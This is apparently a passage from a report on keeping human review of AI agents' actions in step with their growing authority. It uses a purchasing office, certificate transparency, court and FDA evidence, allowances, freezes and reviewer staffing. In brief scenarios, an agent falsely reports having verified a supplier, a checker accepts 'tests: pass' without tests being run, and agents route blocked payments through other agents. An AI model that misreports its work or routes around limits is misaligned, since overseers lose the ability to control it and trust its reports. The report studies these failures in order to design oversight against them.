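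| Step | In the purchasing office | Which of the four laws it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers examine records late | They open the connector's record five weeks after installation | None |
| Reviewers sample records without a plan | They pick whichever records look quick | None |
| Agents or staff write records after the act | An agent places an order on Thursday and files its record on Friday | Decision, record and effect must form one step |
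| Nobody can reconstruct old decisions | Staff have overwritten the spending rules that applied in March | Rerunning a decision must give the same answer |

Late examination and careless sampling break none of the laws, since an institution can obey all four without anybody reading a record.

Sampling is a sensible response to a backlog if reviewers draw the records at random, because the sample then gives a fair estimate of the faults in the rest. If they choose the easy records instead, the estimate can be too low. Suppose a backlog of 380 records includes 300 simple ones, of which 2% are faulty, and 80 complicated ones, of which 20% are faulty. In total, 22 records are faulty, but reviewers who check only simple records will find a 2% fault rate and estimate that there are about 8.

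Once staff realise that nobody reads most records, they have less reason to finish a record before acting. Writing it afterwards breaks the single-step rule, and if the action also bypassed the decision point, it breaks the rule against that too. Staff may also forget to write the record at all. Late records can be hard to spot because a hash chain doesn't show whether an entry was written before the action. Reviewers can check this by comparing the times in the log with the bank's list of payments.

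Reconstruction fails when something needed to rerun the decision is missing. Reviewers can still reconstruct a decision after the rules change if the office has kept the old rules and the agreed summary of the context. But the longer a record goes unreviewed, the more likely it is that someone has replaced the rules, updated a supplier's price list without saving the old one, or left the company.

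Successfully reconstructing a decision does not prove that it was made carefully. If the manager adopts a rule that allows every order from a familiar supplier, each approval under that rule will give the same answer when rerun. The exemption can satisfy all four laws as long as it has its own decision and record. A conscientious reviewer who used judgment but recorded too little context may leave a decision that nobody can reproduce.

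### A delay with a declared limit

Some delay in recording is tolerable if everyone knows its limit and outsiders can tell when someone exceeds it. The web's certificate system works this way. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and companies called certificate authorities issue them. A certificate issued by mistake could let an impostor pose as a bank. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, specified public logs that let website owners find such mistakes. (A later specification has replaced theirs.) The system works as follows:

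1. A certificate authority submits a certificate to a log, which it can do before issuing the final version.
2. The log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period called the *maximum merge delay*.
3. Browsers reject certificates that come without a valid timestamp.
4. The log periodically adds new certificates to a tree of hashes and signs the hash at the top.
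5. Anyone with a timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the tree. If the log cannot supply it, the timestamp is evidence that the log broke its promise.

The proof takes only about 20 hashes for a log of a million certificates. The log can't drop an old certificate undetected either, because anyone can check that a newer version of the tree contains everything in an earlier version.

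A common default for the delay has been 24 hours. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) announced that Google's Chrome browser would require logs of a newer design to limit the delay to one minute or less, so that people could detect certificates faster.

A certificate can therefore be in use for a while before it appears in the public log. On a strict reading, this breaks the rule that the record must exist before the effect, unless the signed timestamp counts as the record. The timestamp serves much of the same purpose, since it exists before any browser accepts the certificate and nobody can deny it later.

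A declared limit also needs a precise definition. In *Maximum Merge Delay*, a discussion on the certificate policy mailing list, one participant pointed out that the original specification was not entirely consistent about what had to happen before the deadline. The log might only have to sign a tree that includes the certificate, or the public might also have to be able to retrieve that tree. Similarly, a purchasing office that promised to "review every new power within five days" would have to decide whether opening the record counts as review.

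The office could use a similar arrangement for its record-review queue. Each new power would come with a signed receipt giving the deadline for a reviewer to examine it, and a program outside the agents' control would list the overdue ones. This would make delays visible but wouldn't guarantee careful review, because software can't prove that a reviewer understood a contract the way it can prove that a certificate is in a log. Laurie and colleagues note that their logs don't prevent mistaken certificates, so somebody still has to monitor the entries and act on what they find.

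### Approval by people who cannot understand the decision

A late or nominal review leaves open who is responsible for the result. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar consider organisations where a named person must approve each decision but agents produce decisions faster than that person can understand them. A *responsibility vacuum* exists for a decision D if it took effect and nobody had both the formal right to make it and the capacity to understand it:

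$$\text{Vacuum}(D) \Leftrightarrow \text{Occurred}(D) \wedge \forall E:\ \neg\bigl(\text{Right}(E,D) \wedge \text{Capacity}(E,D)\bigr)$$

E stands for any person or body that might be responsible. (The paper calls the formal right "authority", which is narrower than an institution's authority.) E has the capacity if it can work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, what the decision does and how it could fail. An expert who has only ten seconds, or who has no access to the contract, does not have that capacity.

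After an incident, an investigator may find that every person and program involved did its job. Suppose the purchasing office pays a fraudulent supplier. The manager who approved the payment relied on checks that had passed because an agent reported verifying the supplier. The software that coordinates the agents had confirmed only that the agent reported finishing. The paper describes a similar chain in software development and includes a short program that accepts an agent's work if its output contains the words "tests: pass", whether or not the agent ran any tests.

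Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that responsibility for such a decision is undefined and that no individual need have made an error. That seems too generous to whoever designed the process. An executive who doubles the number of agents but keeps the same single approver has also made a decision, usually with the authority to make it and enough time to understand it. The paper's definition applies to one payment at a time, so it can miss that person. Its proposed remedies address the problem better. An organisation can limit how many decisions its agents produce, make someone responsible for whole batches or for the system, or let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation.

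The paper also argues that more automated checks can make the problem worse. Reviewers with a fixed amount of time will turn to the evidence they can read fastest, such as a list of passed checks instead of a contract. As they get used to this, they stop opening the original documents and can really understand fewer decisions.

Automated checks may make a reviewer less careful, but they also catch faults. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of faults. The office adds a check that catches 80%, and the reviewer, now less careful, catches only 60% of the rest. Together they miss 8%, a small improvement. If the reviewer caught only 40% of the rest, they would miss 12%, which is worse than the reviewer alone. In this example, the check helps as long as the reviewer catches more than half of the faults the check misses. Those faults are likely to be the ones that require reading the contract,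 so an operator should test the reviewer with planted errors that the automated checks can't detect.

### Sudden collapse or gradual decline

Romanchuk and Bondar claim that review fails suddenly. Let G be the number of decisions that need approval per hour and H the number a reviewer can properly verify. Once

$$G > \tau H$$

for some threshold τ, reviewers have less than the minimum time needed to understand each decision. Verification then "cannot be partially preserved", according to the paper, and ritual approval replaces it. The paper calls this a phase transition and says that it is not a gradual loss of quality. It gives no value for τ and maintains that the argument needs only the threshold's existence.

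Nobody can understand a contract in one second, so there is certainly some minimum time for reviewing each item. Even if reviewers understand nothing below that minimum, a team's performance can decline steadily as the time per item shrinks, because the minimum differs between items. Suppose it ranges evenly from 20 to 60 minutes, and reviewers spend the same time on each item. With 60 minutes per item they understand everything, with 50 minutes three quarters, with 40 minutes half, and with 20 minutes practically nothing.

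The argument also depends on reviewers having to decide on every item that arrives. The paper lists pressure to favour speed over depth as one of its conditions. An office that resists this pressure can give each item a full hour and let the queue grow. Its suppliers will wait longer, but each approval will still be based on a careful review.

The available evidence looks more like a gradual decline in scrutiny than a collapse. US patent examiners' grant rate rose by a few percentage points with each cut in their review time, with no sudden jump. Scrutiny could still collapse if reviewers had much less time than those examiners did.

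*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) is closer to the case of AI institutions. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they asked for changes less often. They also made 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, although the wait for a review rose 3.5-fold. The study interprets this as habituation under a growing workload, in which changes sit longer in the queue and reviewers inspect them less.

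Approvals rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date, which makes better agents a less likely explanation. The typical code change did not get smaller, and approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. The study still doesn't prove that reviewers missed more faults, because they might have learned which agents to trust or how to give them clearer instructions.

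An average over 400 people can also hide sudden changes in individuals. If each reviewer abruptly stopped reading carefully, but on a different day, the average would still rise smoothly. Gradual decline is therefore the better assumption for a team, though individual reviewers may well have sharper limits. An operator who waits for an obvious collapse before acting could miss a long period of weakening review.

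### Appeals courts flooded with immigration cases

An overload in the US courts shows how review can weaken without any change in the official rules. In February 2002 the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 people waiting for an immigration agency to hear their appeals. The agency let single members decide most cases, often without written reasons, and roughly doubled its output. Many more people then appealed to the federal courts, so the agency had cleared its backlog partly by shifting work to those courts. Bulk approvals in a purchasing office might similarly lead to disputed invoices later.

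Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, used this surge as a natural experiment. Most of the new cases went to two regional appeals courts, the Second Circuit (which includes New York) and the Ninth (which includes California). Each court's caseload rose by more than 40%, while the nine other courts in the comparison saw much smaller increases. Huang left out the immigration cases, which might have been weaker than before, and measured how often the courts reversed or sent back trial courts' decisions in unrelated civil cases, which had no obvious reason to change.

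Before the surge, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil decisions and the Ninth about 13%. Huang estimates that three years in, the surge had lowered both rates by about four percentage points, eliminating roughly a third of the expected reversals. The rate stayed fairly steady in the comparison courts. The drop also appeared when Huang counted only cases in which every party had a lawyer.

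An earlier shortage of judges supports this explanation. By 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 judgeships were vacant. Reversals fell during the shortage and rebounded after new judges filled four of the seats. A political shift among the judges can't easily explain both the fall and the rebound, because the departures and the appointments each increased the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents.

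Upholding a decision usually takes less work than reversing it, since a reversal often requires a researched opinion. Patent examiners who are short of time have a similar reason to grant an application. The appeals courts could also uphold more decisions while citing the same legal standards, so a reader of their opinions might not have noticed the change. Civil appeals continued to follow the trend in other courts, so even the people deciding whether to appeal apparently didn't react.

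The study doesn't show that the additional decisions the courts upheld were wrong. Huang suggests that an appeals court with less time may be right to defer more to trial judges, because its main advantage over them is time to reflect. The data don't identify individual judges or show how the workload affected outcomes. Huang also cautions against applying the four-point estimate to other surges and mentions possible tipping points, so the study doesn't rule out a threshold.

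Later work has only partly confirmed the result. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, reproduced the estimates with Huang's data but not with a separate database of court opinions, and attributes the difference to poor data. Howell also found that each new judgeship on state appeals courts was associated with a 0.5 percentage point rise in reversal rates, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.3. The evidence that overload weakens review is therefore better than the evidence that hiring restores it, although the Second Circuit's rebound is encouraging.

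### Warning signs

The courts' reversal rates changed while their published standards stayed the same, so an operator has to monitor what reviewers do as well as what the procedures require. The measures are more informative together. In particular, an operator can learn little from a rising approval rate without also knowing what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers catch.

Reviewing time should include only the time someone spends on an item. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the total time to get a review rose while reviewers' comments declined, so a manager who looked only at the total might have thought that people were being more careful. The age of the oldest item can also mislead, because it falls when a manager exempts a category or approves a batch, so the operator should record exemptions and batch approvals alongside it. To test reconstruction, the operator can rerun a few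 randomly chosen old decisions each month.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest item keeps getting older, or has waited past the point where someone could cheaply undo the action | Reviewers are falling behind or avoiding hard items | One item is waiting for information from outside |
| Time per item falls although the items are no simpler | Reviewers are rushing or relying on passed checks | Better tools have removed routine work |
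| The approval rate rises while reviewers request fewer changes and less evidence | Approval has become a habit | The agents' proposals have improved |
| Reviewers miss more seeded errors | Review has become less thorough | The new seeded errors are harder, or there are too few to judge |
| Old decisions fail reconstruction | Rules or context are missing, or somebody wrote the record afterwards | The software that reruns decisions has a fault |

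## Limiting new authority to what can be reviewed

An operator whose reviewers are falling behind can add review capacity or cut the work that reaches them, the two remedies that Romanchuk and Bondar name for an unstable queue. Cutting the work is usually faster, because an operator can stop granting powers immediately but may need months to find and train a reviewer. The table lists five ways to cut the work, from mildest to most severe. The triggers are suggestions for the purchasing office and don't come from a tested standard.

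| Measure | Who triggers it | On what measure | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly allowance of new authority | The operator, as a standing rule | Review time left after existing work | The operator raises it when tests show more capacity |
| Expiry | A clock in the decision point | The end date set with the permission | A reviewer renews the permission after checking how agents used it |
| Slowing or pausing low-priority agents | A program or the reviewer on duty | The oldest item is close to the point where undoing it becomes costly | The program restarts agents one at a time once the queue is short |
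| Refusal by default | A timer on each request | Nobody has decided by the deadline | A reviewer approves a new request |
| Withdrawal of authority | A named person who can revoke it | Existing powers alone create more work than reviewers can do, or agents have misused a power | The office applies again, as for a new power |

### From an allowance to withdrawal

The purchasing office has had an allowance of a sort all along, at 5 new units a week. A fixed allowance like this fails because powers that the office already holds keep creating work. Suppose the operator wants to hold the load at 60 items a week, the level at which the average wait was about 10 hours. At 4 items for each new unit and 0.4 a week for each unit held, an office that holds A units can add

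$$\frac{60 - 0.4A}{4}$$

units that week. This gives 5 units when the office holds 100, 2.5 when it holds 125 and none when it holds 150. Without more reviewers or quicker reviews, the office can approach 150 units but never pass it. Unused allowance should lapse at the end of the week, since reviewers can't save their unused hours either.

The allowance has to be measured in review work and apply to the whole office. Naito warns that limiting the number of submissions encourages submitters to put more into each one. An agent limited to one request a week might ask for a payment connector, a bank login and a higher spending limit together. A separate limit for each agent also fails if agents can start more agents.

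Expiry removes powers that nobody needs any more. Törnberg suggests a similar principle for AI agents that edit scientific work, whose authority would depend on demonstrated performance rather than being permanent. However, renewals take reviewers' time, because someone must decide whether the office should keep each power. Suppose the office holds 130 units and renewing each one takes one review item. If permissions last 26 weeks, renewals add 5 items a week. If they last four weeks, renewals add about 33, nearly half of the office's capacity, and reviewers would probably start renewing everything unread. Expiry also reduces danger more than it reduces work, because the powers that lapse are mostly unused and so create few high-risk actions to review.

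Pausing an agent leaves its authority in place but stops it from taking new high-risk actions. The office could pause the agent that looks for cheaper suppliers and keep running the one that follows up on late deliveries. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, run with 50 random seeds, a design that slowed the agent when it exceeded a soft limit had 89.5% fewer overruns than one that relied only on machine-readable policy rules. This is only indirect evidence that slowing agents would shorten a review queue, because the limit applied to the agent's own activity. Restarting also needs care, because the queue could fill again if every paused agent resumes on Monday with a week of saved-up requests.

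Refusal by default applies to single requests. In Besanson's design, if a manager refuses a request, the agent goes back to plan something else. If nobody answers, the agent's run ends, which at least keeps it from resubmitting the request to a crowded queue. If the manager changes an order, the software checks the new version before placing it. Agents that know the current limits when they plan will make fewer requests that somebody has to refuse.

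Withdrawal works only on things the operator can switch off. Romanchuk and Bondar count a component as inside the institution only if the institution can set the component's policy, stop it or revoke its access, and guarantee records of what it does. An outside vendor's payment service may fail this test, although the office can still revoke its own login. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can act alone only while it governs every agent in the system. If the office's agents have made commitments in a marketplace that several companies share, the operator may need those companies' help to undo the commitments.

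### An early freeze and a late one

A *freeze* sets the allowance for new authority to zero. It stops the 20 items a week that new powers create, but high-risk actions under existing powers continue. The result depends heavily on when the operator acts:

| Freeze at the start of week | Authority held | Weekly load afterwards | Items already waiting | Weeks to clear them at a capacity of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
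| 6 | 130 | 52 | 0 | – |
| 12 | 160 | 64 | 30 | about 4 |
| 15 | 175 | 70 | 72 | 36 |
| 16 | 180 | 72 | 90 | never |
| 17 | 185 | 74 | 110 | never, and the backlog grows by 2 a week |

A freeze in week 6 leaves reviewers with time for 20 more items a week than they receive. If the freeze comes in week 12, they need a month to clear the backlog. A freeze in week 16 or 17 comes too late for them ever to clear it.

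The load from existing authority, as a share of capacity, is a better trigger for a freeze than the backlog. In this office, that load reaches capacity at 180 units (0.4 × 180 = 72), and the operator should freeze well before then.

By week 17, the operator has to withdraw authority or add capacity. Withdrawing 5 units brings the load down to 72 items a week and stops the backlog from growing. To clear the 110 waiting items within ten weeks, the operator has to cut the load to 61 by withdrawing about 33 units, nearly a fifth of what the office holds. Pausing agents that account for 20 units would cut the load by 8 items a week and clear the backlog in a little over 18 weeks. Adding one reviewer who could start immediately would clear it in five weeks. These figures assume that every unit creates the same amount of work. The operator should look for powers that lead to many high-risk actions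 and bring in little business, because withdrawing unused ones won't shorten the queue.

### A fast path for withdrawals

The test for structural changes flags removals as well as additions. If this puts removals in the approval queue, a request in week 17 to revoke a misused credential would wait about a week and a half behind requests for new powers, and the agents could keep using the credential in the meantime.

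The decision point can avoid this by allowing withdrawals automatically. It still decides and then writes a witness record before the credential stops working, so a fast withdrawal can satisfy all four of Romanchuk and Bondar's laws. The record then goes to the record-review queue, where a reviewer can check whether the withdrawal left a payment half-finished.

The fast path should exclude removals that loosen control, such as dropping an approval step or switching off a log. Restoring a permission also needs ordinary approval, because otherwise an agent could withdraw an old permission and restore it with a new expiry date.

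### Naito's Flow-by-Flow

Flow-by-Flow, Naito's proposal for institutions that accept work from anyone, supplements the effort score with a cap on review time and a costly route for excess submissions.

The cap limits the hours that reviewers spend, for example to 100 a week across an office. Reviewers take submissions in order, examine each to the required depth and carry over whatever they don't finish. If a submission takes more work than its score predicted, they can complete fewer that week rather than hurry. The cap protects the depth of review but doesn't limit the length of the queue. If demand grows by a fixed percentage each year, the institution can keep the queue bounded only by admitting a share of demand that shrinks towards zero.

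A submission goes straight into the queue if its score is below a threshold and the submitter is within a personal allowance. Anything else takes the costly route, for which Naito derives four requirements:

1. **Nobody judges the content.** An automated judge makes errors that submitters can learn to exploit, and a human judge uses up the time that the cap protects.
2. **The route takes no reviewer time that grows with the number of submissions.** Otherwise the route would become as overloaded as the review it protects.
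3. **A verified person pays with their own time.** A fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people, and without identity checks a submitter could get around the limit with fake accounts.
4. **Each submission pays separately.** If one pass could clear a whole batch, a submitter could send thousands of machine-written documents at almost no extra cost.

To show that one route can meet all four, Naito describes an office where submitters prove their identity, wait, prove it again and receive a single-use code. With a base time of two hours, a submission that scores eight times the threshold requires a 16-hour wait. Naito doesn't recommend this version, because the burden would be greatest for people who are disabled, poor or far from an office. It would also do little to deter valuable submissions. If a submission is worth 10,000 to the submitter and scores twice the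 threshold, and waiting costs the submitter 30 an hour, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter them.

Naito then compared Flow-by-Flow with simply strengthening review, for example by hiring, in 100,000 simulated cases. Each case drew its values from these ranges:

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Load at the start, as a share of capacity | 10–50% |
| Yearly growth in submissions before any limit | 10–27% |
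| Yearly growth in effort per submission | 10–40% |
| Capacity added each year without Flow-by-Flow, as a share of the starting level | 10–20% |
| Capacity added each year with Flow-by-Flow | 2–8% |
| Share of load that the score removes at first | 50–95% |
| Years until that effect wears off | 5–50 |

Flow-by-Flow also limited submissions to twice their starting number. Load exceeded capacity after a median of five years without the design and eight years with it. The median gain was three years, and the middle half of the gains ranged from one to four years.

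If the score's effect wears off within about six years, Flow-by-Flow lasts longer than strengthening review alone in fewer than half of the cases, however strong the effect was at first. Naito expects that submitters may beat the score within a year or two, so three years is probably too optimistic. The plain limit on submissions is more reliable. As long as it took no resources from review, it never did worse than strengthening review alone, and it lasted longer in about 80% of the cases where submissions grew by 50 to 100% a year.

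### When the institution makes its own requests

The purchasing office's operator can set the allowance directly, so it doesn't need a waiting room. A waiting room wouldn't work on agents anyway, because they lose almost nothing by waiting an hour. The operator can also ask staff to rank requests by their content, because no outside applicant has a right to a hearing. It can withdraw powers it has already granted, whereas a patent office can't reduce the number of inventors.

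Parts of Naito's four requirements are still useful inside an organisation. The separate payment requirement becomes a rule that each approval covers one power. The personal time requirement suggests that a named manager should write the case for any request above the allowance. An agent can produce a hundred persuasive justifications in a minute, but a manager who has to write each one personally will probably send only those that matter.

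However, the company that runs the purchasing office has a conflict of interest because it profits from the office's growth, whereas a patent office gains little from any particular application. If the manager who wants the new powers also sets the allowance, they will tend to raise it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Somebody else, such as the head of audit, should set it based on measured review capacity.

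### Refusing or approving when time runs out

In week 17, the purchasing office receives 94 items and has time to review 72, so 22 get no decision that week, leaving aside the older backlog. If one in ten is faulty, refusing all 22 would stop about 2 faulty requests but also hold up about 20 sound ones, while approving them all would let the faulty ones through with the rest. Refusal is the better default if a faulty request does more than about nine times as much harm as holding up a sound one. A faulty request for a new payment credential easily does that much harm, but a small faulty order that the office can cancel may not. For such orders, it is more honest to move the whole category to the record-review queue than to approve requests automatically when the time for review runs out.

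When managers make this comparison, they are likely to underestimate the harm from bad approvals. Refusals produce complaints the same day, but the damage from a bad approval may appear months later, or the person who set the rule may never hear about it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides some evidence of how deadlines affect expert reviewers. Since 1992 it has collected fees from drug companies in return for meeting review deadlines, now six months for priority drugs and ten for most others. It aims to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs.

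The FDA could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* quotes an FDA official's objection that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted in July 2008 to leaving out four or five safety warnings, but replied that the FDA's records had also missed many. After the correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. This gap was smaller than first reported and rested on only about two dozen drugs with problems. Only 28% of the drugs in this count were approved near a deadline, so the FDA and Carpenter were apparently classifying approvals differently.

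Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with data on 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, the company's experience and other factors. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers in a hurry cut short the final work on labels and risk warnings. Drugs approved near a deadline might still have differed in ways the study didn't measure. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli criticized the analysis in a published comment, *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the dispute continued between largely the same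 parties.

The timing effect is clearer than the safety effect. Among priority drugs still under review, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the rate fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. After the deadline, a drug no longer counted towards the agency's yearly target, so the FDA had less reason to hurry. The purchasing office could produce the same pattern if it rewards reviewers for the share of items they finish within five days. To avoid this, late items should keep counting until somebody has reviewed them.

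None of this evidence directly tests approval by default, because the FDA can refuse a drug. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, told reporters that the agency won't approve a drug if it isn't ready, according to CTV News. A rule that approves unanswered requests would remove that safeguard, so it would probably do more harm than a deadline that only puts pressure on reviewers. Deadlines also have benefits. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes, and patients gained earlier access to drugs that worked. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may do more good than harm. The 2008 authors wanted to rely more on staffing and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times.

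### What the limits cost

If the operator freezes new authority in week 6 and never lifts the freeze, the office holds 130 units in week 52 instead of 360. Most of the powers it didn't receive would probably have done no harm, and some would have saved money. Under Naito's test, the harm a limit prevents has to exceed the total losses it causes, including everybody's lost time. Naito doesn't claim that Flow-by-Flow passes this test in any particular field. An operator can at least record what each delayed request cost, such as a missed discount, and compare the total with the price of another reviewer.

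Competitors may not accept the same limits. If a rival's agents can open a supplier account in an hour and the office needs a week, suppliers may offer the rival better terms. Naito expects a similar problem between countries, since applicants could move to a patent office with no cap. Limits also meet organised resistance. In 2007 the US Patent Office adopted a rule that allowed applicants 25 claims per application as of right, but it rescinded the rule in 2009 after a court challenge.

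People and agents will also look for ways around the limit. A buyer might place an order with a personal login because the agent's request is stuck. An agent that can't make a payment might ask the finance department's agent to make it. A strict limit makes these workarounds more attractive, so whoever sets one should also check the bank's payment list for purchases that bypassed the decision point. If workarounds are common, the operator may get more control from a looser limit that people follow.

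### An emergency exception

Suppose the cooling system in the company's food warehouse fails on a Friday night, and the only repair firm available isn't an approved supplier. Under refusal by default, the stock spoils. Without an official way to pay the firm, somebody will find an unofficial one. Naito proposes priority lanes for urgent cases, defined by the formal type of case so that nobody has to judge how deserving each one is. The purchasing office could adopt that idea with the following rules:

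1. The operator lists in advance the kinds of event that qualify, such as the failure of safety or storage equipment.
2. A named person on call decides each case. That person doesn't manage the purchasing office, and no agent can approve its own request.
3. The permission covers one supplier and a fixed sum. Agents can't pass it on or use it to obtain other powers.
4. The decision point writes the witness record before any money moves.
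5. The permission ends after 48 hours, and only a full review can extend it.
6. Within five working days, a reviewer examines the decision and everything the agents did with the permission.
7. If that review is late, every further exception needs a second approver until somebody has completed it.

Expiry stops an unreviewed power from becoming permanent, but it doesn't undo what the agents did in those 48 hours. They may have signed a maintenance contract with the repair firm or left it on the list of approved suppliers. The reviewer has to look for anything still in effect after the permission expired and either end it or send it through the approval queue.

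Requiring a second approver after a late review is a milder penalty than closing the emergency route, which could leave the next warehouse without cooling. Some people will still call ordinary requests emergencies, but they have much less reason to if each exception is deducted from the next week's allowance, because the office gains speed but no extra authority. If the same kind of emergency comes up three times in a quarter, the office probably needs a standing power to handle it, and a manager should request one in the ordinary way.

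## Paying for and staffing more review

Limits on new authority delay the need for more reviewers, but if the purchasing office is to keep growing, somebody has to pay for them and start hiring months before the extra work arrives.

### From a forecast to posts

To turn a load forecast into posts, an operator divides the hours of work by the hours that one reviewer can really supply:

$$\text{posts} = \frac{\text{items per week} \times \text{hours per item}}{\text{review hours per week} \times \text{share of weeks present} \times \text{target use}}$$

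Each of the office's reviewers has 24 hours a week for review. Suppose each is on leave for six weeks a year, and the operator wants to fill only five sixths of their time, as in week 0, so that the office can clear bursts of work quickly. One post then supplies 24 × 46/52 × 5/6, or about 17.7 hours a week. The week 0 load of 60 items, at an hour each, needs 3.4 posts, so the office is already one reviewer short in week 0 once leave is counted.

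Suppose also that recruiting takes 12 weeks and training takes another eight:

| Post | Needed from week | Load that week | Start hiring in week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0 | 60 | −20 |
| 5th | 6 | 72 | −14 |
| 6th | 15 | 90 | −5 |
| 7th | 24 | 108 | 4 |
| 8th | 32 | 124 | 12 |
| 9th | 41 | 142 | 21 |
| 10th | 50 | 160 | 30 |

An operator who first considers hiring in week 0 is already late in filling three posts. In the 20 weeks it takes to hire and train a reviewer, the weekly load rises by 40 items, more than two reviewers can handle, so hiring to match today's load will always fall short.

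Training also uses up existing capacity. If each trainee takes four hours a week from an experienced reviewer, hiring three people at once takes 96 hours over the eight weeks of training. At one hour per item, that would add 96 items to the backlog of an office with no slack, so a team that waits until it is overloaded to hire will fall further behind before the new reviewers can help.

The formula is slightly too cautious for large teams, because more reviewers sharing a queue can each be busier without making waits longer. In week 52, nine posts would put about eight people on duty. They would be busy 85% of the time, with an average wait of half a review time, compared with 1.4 review times for the original three.

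Operators can easily underestimate the hours each item takes. Naito divides the work into identifying what kind of statement an output contains, judging it, and responding, for example by writing a reasoned refusal. More accurate agents may reduce the judging but not the responding, which grows with the number of items the institution accepts. An operator who times only the judging will therefore hire too few people.

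It is safest to train the reviewer before granting the authority. If load grows by a percentage, even prompt hiring only postpones the overload. One post covers the high-risk actions from about 44 units of authority. If a reviewer costs $100,000 a year (another invented figure), reviewing each unit costs about $2,300 a year. The payment connector, at 4 units, costs about $9,000 a year, plus about $1,700 for the original decision. The operator could charge this to the department that wants the connector, giving it a reason to ask whether the connector is worth the money.

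### Drug-review fees

The US drug regulator, the FDA, uses a more elaborate version of this charge. Drug companies pay a fee for each application, about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 for a full application with clinical data, and a yearly fee for each approved product. Every year the FDA starts from the previous year's base revenue, adds inflation and some other items, and then makes a *capacity planning adjustment*. Its fee notices describe four steps:

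1. Forecast how many applications, supplements, meetings and other items will arrive next year.
2. Convert the forecast into full-time staff, using records of how long reviewers spent on each type of work, and compare the result with the staff available.
3. Ask managers whether the agency could really hire and use the extra people, and reduce the number if not.
4. Multiply the remaining posts by the full cost of a post.

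The formula tracks the number of items and the time each one takes, so it measures workload better than a count of applications. The third step keeps companies from paying for posts that the FDA can't fill, but the work still has to be done. If the purchasing office is forecast to need three more reviewers and the operator can find only one, the operator should also reduce the office's allowance of new authority. The FDA can't do the equivalent, because it doesn't control how many applications arrive.

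The second step relies on recorded review times, so if deadlines have rushed reviewers for years, the forecast will be based on rushed reviews. The records also won't reflect a new type of product that needs much more work until reviewers have worked on some.

An agency paid by the application could be tempted to please the companies that apply. The US law reduces that temptation by fixing the revenue target in advance. About 20% comes from application fees, which companies owe whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and 80% from yearly product fees. One more approval spreads the same total over one more product, so the FDA doesn't earn more by approving it. The FDA still depends on the industry for the fee program as a whole, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. Those goals include the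 review deadlines, which may have made approvals near the deadline less safe.

### Fees based on a bank's assets

Banks pay for supervision mostly according to their size. The Federal Reserve charges each large banking company, in outline,

$$\text{fee} = \$50{,}000 + r \times \text{assets}$$

The Federal Reserve sets the fee rate so that the fees add up to its estimated cost of supervising the companies that pay them. This divides the total in proportion to company size but doesn't determine what the total should be. The Federal Reserve also passes the money on to the US Treasury, so when a bank triples in size, as Silicon Valley Bank did, its fee roughly triples but its supervisors get no extra money from it.

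The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps the fees it collects. It charges poorly rated banks 1.5 or 2 times the normal assessment on part of their assets. Riskier banks therefore pay more, provided the ratings are right. If supervisors are slow to downgrade a bank, the surcharge also starts late.

Assets are easy to verify and hard to hide, which is an advantage over a complexity score, but they don't reflect changes in what a bank does with its money. Charging an AI institution per agent or per dollar of turnover would have the same weakness. The purchasing office could add a credential for borrowing money without changing either number.

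A supervisor funded by fees can also become dependent on one large payer. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in 2008, had provided as much as 15% of the revenue of its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Between 2004 and 2008, examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, but the office did little to make it fix them. The fees were only one possible reason, since the office favoured light supervision in general. But a supervisor that could lose that much revenue if one bank changes its charter has a reason to avoid confronting that bank. A purchasing office that pays its reviewers out of the savings from new powers would create the same incentive.

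### Outside assessors inside AI companies

In late 2026, two AI developers let outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

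The terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
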